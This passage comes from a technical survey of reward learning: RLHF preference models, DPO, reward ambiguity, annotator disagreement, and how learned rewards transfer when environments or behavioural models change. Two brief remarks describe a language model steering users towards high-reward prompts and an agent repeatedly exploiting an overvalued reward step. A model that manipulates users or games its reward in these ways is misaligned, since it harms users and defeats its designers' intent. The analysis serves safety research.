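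This guarantee has a drawback. Potential shaping lowers V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged. If people compared trajectories by regret, the true and shaped rewards in the two-state world would again be indistinguishable, even with trajectories from both starting states. So although regret is better evidence about what to do, partial return can reveal more about which state a person prefers.

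*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested which preference model people follow and whether training can change it. Participants learned the rewards in a grid world where a vehicle makes deliveries, then compared pairs of short clips. In the training experiment, which had ten people per group, a noiseless regret model correctly predicted 69% of untrained people's choices, while partial return predicted 54%. Teaching people to calculate partial return raised the partial return model's accuracy to 75.5%.

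Changing only the question had a smaller effect. When nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", partial return predicted 65% of their choices, compared with 55% for the group asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not make regret a better predictor of people's choices, perhaps because they were already judging that way.

But preferences that agreed better with partial return did not always produce a better reward. The algorithm often learned poor rewards from people trained to use partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the constant shift was the cause. They had generated the clips from random actions, without ensuring that some ended early. They added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the goal in fewer than three steps and the other did not end. Partial-return learning then produced near-optimal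 behaviour more often at every data size, while regret-based learning changed little.

This supports their explanation, but they computed the 50 extra answers from the true reward, so the accuracy of those answers may also explain some of the improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements about both partial return and regret. For example, partial return captures the judgement that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret captures the judgement that buying the ticket is usually a bad decision.

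### Rewards for language models

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. The developers treat each answer as a single action, with the prompt x as the state. Partial return and regret then give the same preferences, because V\*(x) is the same for both answers.

Comparisons between two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x determine only the difference between their rewards, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any function b(x) to the reward leaves these differences unchanged, so a learned score of 5 for an answer to one prompt and 3 for an answer to another does not mean that the first answer was better.

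This ambiguity does not affect the usual training objective. Developers train the model to maximise reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, π_ref. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ), summed over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(b(x)/λ), which cancels.

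Rafailov and colleagues used this fact in 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as Cao and colleagues did for a noisy demonstrator. The unknown term λ log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy to people's preferences without training a separate reward model.

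An error in the scale of the learned rewards changes which policy is best. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their true rewards differ by 1, and λ = 1. The best policy under the true rewards chooses the better answer 73% of the time. If the learned rewards are twice as large, the best policy under them chooses it 88% of the time. Developers can correct the error by adjusting λ if the scale is off by the same factor on every prompt, but not if the factor varies from prompt to prompt.

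The cancellation also requires the conversation to end with the answer. If an answer influences the user's next prompt, it also influences the next b(x), so a model could learn to steer users towards prompts with high b(x).

Without a noise model, comparisons reveal even less about the reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reconstruct the reward behind a trained language model by requiring its answers to score higher than those of the original model. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and many choices of weights meet this requirement. For difficult pairs they also require a minimum margin, and they prove that this shrinks the set of possible weights. But multiplying all the weights by a large enough number achieves any margin unless the two answers are tied, so the margin rules out hardly any rankings of the answers. The better rewards they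 report must be due more to how their algorithm chooses among the remaining weights than to the smaller set.

### When people disagree

A 60–40 split in preferences between two answers might mean that everyone finds them almost equally good, or that people hold strong and opposing views. The Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same small difference in reward.

Some newer models therefore learn a mean r and a standard deviation s for each answer's reward. If the rewards follow normal distributions, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is

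F((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons cannot determine both quantities. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, both numbers can even differ between prompts.

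Fang and colleagues solve this with two "anchors", labels that record whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1, and the low bar is one standard deviation below that mean, so s = 1. If a second answer clears the low bar 69% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its mean is also 1, but the low bar is half a standard deviation below it, so s = 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

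The method improved reward models on four data sets with diverging preferences. However, the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. These labels make the mean and variance identifiable on the judge's scale, which may differ from the scale of the people whose preferences the reward model should represent.

Sometimes no reward function fits the comparisons. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

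*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also studies a model in which at least three people rank the answers, and each ranking is random but tends to put better answers first. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. This result does not show how badly the best-fitting reward model would perform, because a single cycle among thousands of mediocre answers is enough to satisfy it.

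In the three-person example, the algorithm would still return a reward function. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although two of the three people prefer the same answer in each pair.

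## When does the remaining ambiguity lead to bad behaviour?

An agent can usually act well on an ambiguous reward if it stays in the environment that produced the evidence and people behave as the algorithm assumes. When either condition fails, a reward that fits the evidence perfectly can make terrible behaviour optimal.

### The same environment

Finding an optimal policy requires little information about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment most kinds of evidence are enough: exact returns, noisy comparisons, and demonstrations from people who are Boltzmann-rational, who are entropy-regularised, or who take only optimal actions and sometimes take each of them. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking.

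Learning algorithms often do not reach the optimal policy, so it also matters whether the reward ranks the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

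These changes preserve the ranking because shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, S'-redistribution leaves it unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive constant. No other kind of change preserves the ranking. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible sets of weights form a convex region. Two weighted sums rank all points of this region in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a term that is constant over the region. The only such terms are shaping terms, averaged over next states.

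Two rewards with the same optimal policy can rank other policies very differently. In the two-state world, an agent that starts in A and stays there forever earns 0 under the true reward, and so does an agent that keeps moving between A and B. But a perfect demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine how much reward an agent loses by leaving B, so it also fits rewards under which moving back and forth is nearly optimal and others under which it is disastrous.

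A noisy demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, neither of which changes how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate therefore call the ambiguity "unproblematic", provided that the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes and the agent uses the reward with the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

### A changed environment

Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions in state A of the two-state world, so that "stay" now leads to B and "move" leaves the agent in A. The learner has stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, in which "move" in A earns 9. The agent can repeat "move" forever, for a learned return of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Its true return is 0, although it could have earned 9 by going to B and staying there. If it started in B, it would accept the penalty of 10 to get back to A.

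The 9 was a bonus for arriving in B, but the table attaches it to the action. Averaging the shaping term over next states builds the old transition probabilities into the reward. If the learner had instead stored the term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the agent would get 0 for remaining in A and 9 for reaching B, whichever action it took. This form cancels along every trajectory regardless of the transition probabilities, so it is harmless in any environment with the same discount factor.

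If the reward can depend on the next state, S'-redistribution is another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 101 for the first state and −99 for the second has the same average, so it produces the same behaviour. If the odds change to 60:40, the true average is still 1, but the learned reward's average becomes 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21.

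Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can arise wherever the transition probabilities change. Whatever numbers we assign to the affected state-action pairs, some reward function fits the old environment as well as the true reward does and has exactly those numbers as its average rewards in the new one. The proof treats the next-state rewards as unknowns in two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. A smaller change in the probabilities requires more extreme rewards. If the odds shift only to 50.1:49.9, rewards of 10,001 and −9,999 again average 21.

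The theorem depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. Restricting the reward to states and actions removes S'-redistribution, but transfer can still fail, as it does when state A is rewired. A state-only reward avoids both problems in a task that never ends, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and behaviour identifies it up to a constant.

Comparisons of outcomes are also more useful here than demonstrations, because they distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories therefore determine how to rank policies under new transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same and no new transitions become reachable.

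Changing the discount factor can lead to bad behaviour even if the transitions stay the same. If we shape the true reward in the original two-state world with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1,000, entering B gives a reward of −900, staying there gives 101 per step and leaving gives 1,000. With γ = 0.9, staying in B forever is worth 1,010 and leaving is worth 1,008.1, so the best action is still to stay. With γ = 0.89, staying is worth only 918, less than the 1,000 for leaving, so the agent leaves B and never returns. Under the true reward, it should stay in B for either discount factor.

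*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong a learned reward can be with a distance called STARC. The ordinary distance between two tables of rewards would be misleading, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing any decision, and reversing the sign of a tiny reward produces a small distance but reverses every preference. To compute STARC, for each of the two rewards one takes all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and S'-redistribution, picks the smallest (by the sum of its squared entries) and scales it to length 1. STARC is half the ordinary distance between the two resulting vectors. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

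Skalse and Abate use this measure to prove that demonstrations give no guarantee about how well a learned reward will transfer. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change at all, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as the measure allows. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions never affect the next state.

These are worst cases, and when the change is small, only extreme rewards produce them. In the example with γ = 0.89, Φ(B) must be below −100 for the agent to leave B. An algorithm that favours small rewards would avoid this failure, although nothing in the data supports that preference.

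Stronger assumptions make positive results possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known bound on the weights. Its algorithm chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In an entirely new environment, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

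### A wrong model of the person

Suppose an algorithm assumes the behavioural model f, but the person follows g. With unlimited data, the algorithm returns some reward function R' that satisfies f(R') = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mistake if every such R' is equivalent to the true reward R\*. "Equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies the same way. They prove that f is robust exactly when the person behaves as f would predict for some reward equivalent to their own.

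The table gives the resulting conditions for the three standard models. The definition also requires that the person never does anything the assumed model rules out.

| Assumed model | When a wrong model still gives the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | The person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
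| Entropy-regularised | The person acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same optimal policies | The person is entropy-regularised with a different λ |

Suppose that, out of habit, the person in the two-state world moves from A 60% of the time and stays in B 95% of the time, instead of the 71% and 87% that the Boltzmann model predicts for β = 1. The algorithm then infers gaps in value of 0.4 and 2.9 instead of 0.9 and 1.9. It still identifies the best actions, but the inferred reward makes staying in A forever worth about 10 more than moving back and forth, while both earn 0 under the true reward. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.32.

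The Boltzmann model's tolerance has limited use because it requires people to take the best action most often in every state. When they do, an agent can find the optimal policy by copying their most common action, without inferring a reward. The condition fails for anyone who usually makes the same mistake, such as a procrastinator who stays in A 60% of the time. Even an entropy-regularised person can violate it, because they may prefer an action that leaves them more freedom to behave randomly later.

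None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. A person with γ = 0.9 behaves identically under the true reward and the one shaped with Φ(B) = −1,000, so an algorithm that assumes γ = 0.89 gives the same answer for both. But the two rewards have different optimal policies at γ = 0.89, so the answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would. However close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can be at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. The same holds for the transition probabilities. This sensitivity is a serious obstacle to using IRL to find out what people want, since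 estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

There is some evidence that errors are more manageable in practice. Skalse and Abate describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. In the setting Villin and colleagues study, an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The two theoretical results don't conflict, because Villin and colleagues bound the weights of known features and count only the return lost by the final policy, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward and compare the rankings of all policies.

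### Inferring reward and irrationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot learn both a person's reward and a behavioural model from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and the "planner" p is the rule that turns rewards into a policy, including all of the person's biases. The observer knows the policy p(R) and wants to recover R.

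Any reward can explain any observed policy, because some planner produces that policy from that reward. Someone who goes to B and stays there may be rational and like B, or may hate B and always choose the worst available action. Observing them in more environments doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. If an agent relies on such evidence, then whatever policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

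Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the second description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Turning a reasonable explanation (p, R) into the opposite one only requires reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the program. Other bad explanations are probably simpler than the reasonable one. For example, the person might get a reward of 1 for exactly the actions they take and choose actions greedily. That explanation needs little more than a description of the policy, while a realistic account of human biases would be long. The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to hold for any reasonable language.

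They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the person's reward or rationality that behaviour alone cannot establish. One example is the assumption that people take the best action more often than any other, which the table shows is enough to find the optimal policy in a fixed environment. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational.

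### Telling the causes of error apart

A learned reward can be wrong because of ambiguity, a wrong behavioural model or too little data, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose an observer sees the person in the two-state world move from A 60% of the time and stay in B 95% of the time. If the observer has seen only 20 choices in each state, the person may well be Boltzmann-rational with true frequencies of 71% and 87%, and more data will correct the estimate. If the person is acting out of habit, more data will make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. Even if the Boltzmann model is right, more data will not distinguish the true reward from the shaped one, so the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as comparisons.

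*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a further problem, statistical misspecification. This occurs when the functions available to the algorithm can't represent the right policy or Q-function, for example because its neural network is too small. A larger network could fix this, but not a wrong assumption about the person.

Too little data can cause errors as large as those from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behavioural model in which small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an almost completely wrong reward. Suppose someone takes the better action 50.1% of the time in both states. Even with 10,000 observations per state, each estimated frequency is typically off by half a percentage point, so the observer might easily estimate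 49.9% in both states and infer a reward that ranks all policies in the opposite order.

STARC distance ignores scale, so it is largest when the learned reward reverses a person's preferences, even if the person hardly cares which action they take. But if β is unknown, nearly random choices might also come from someone who cares a great deal and makes many mistakes, and reversing that person's preferences would be harmful.

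A low average error on the training data does not rule out bad behaviour. Suppose a learned reward is correct on 999 of every 1,000 training steps and 10 too high on the other. Its average error is 0.01, but an agent that finds a way to repeat the overvalued step will gain 10 in false reward each time.

### Planning for the worst case

When the evidence leaves several rewards possible, most algorithms pick one and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them. They criticise testing whether every reward in the feasible set gives the same result, because this is often hard to check. The test is also only qualitative, so evidence fails it whether choosing the wrong reward would barely affect the outcome or ruin it.

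They replace the test with a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing output x if the true reward is r. When the output is a policy for a new environment, for example, the loss is the return that it gives up compared with the best policy under r. If F is the feasible set, their method chooses

x̂ = arg min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).

A minimax rule picks the output whose worst-case loss over the rewards in the feasible set F is smallest. That loss measures how badly things could go. If the desired output is a reward function, the best choice may lie outside F, just as the centre of a ring is not part of the ring.

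This problem can be difficult to solve in general, so Lazzati and Metelli develop an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the special case of estimating how much higher a person's expected return is under one policy than under another. Rob-ReL accepts noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies, and demonstrations that fall short of optimal by at most a stated amount. It uses this evidence to rule out rewards, then finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M that the remaining rewards allow. It reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Its data and computation needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

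In an experiment with the Rob-ReL algorithm, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The items lie on a three-lane road, and the task is to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left a feasible range of −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

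The estimate's error was much smaller than the guarantee allowed, but the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. Simply answering 0 would have had a maximum error of 1.02. The method is useful here mainly because it shows how little the six pieces of feedback determine. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large, in which case the user must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

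The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, so it can fail if the behavioural model is wrong. Allowing for less competent demonstrators makes the set more likely to contain the true reward, but also enlarges the set, which can raise the worst-case loss.

Planning for the worst case can lead to the wrong choice even when the true reward is in the set. Suppose a planner in the rewired two-state world knows only that the reward is either the true one or the shaped one. Staying in A loses 9 under the true reward and nothing under the shaped one. Going to B loses nothing under the true reward and 90 under the shaped one. If the planner must choose one of these plans, it stays in A, where the true return is 0, because the shaped reward has larger values. Lazzati and Metelli limit this effect by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1. When the shaped reward is rescaled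 to that range, going to B loses at most 4.7, so the planner chooses B.
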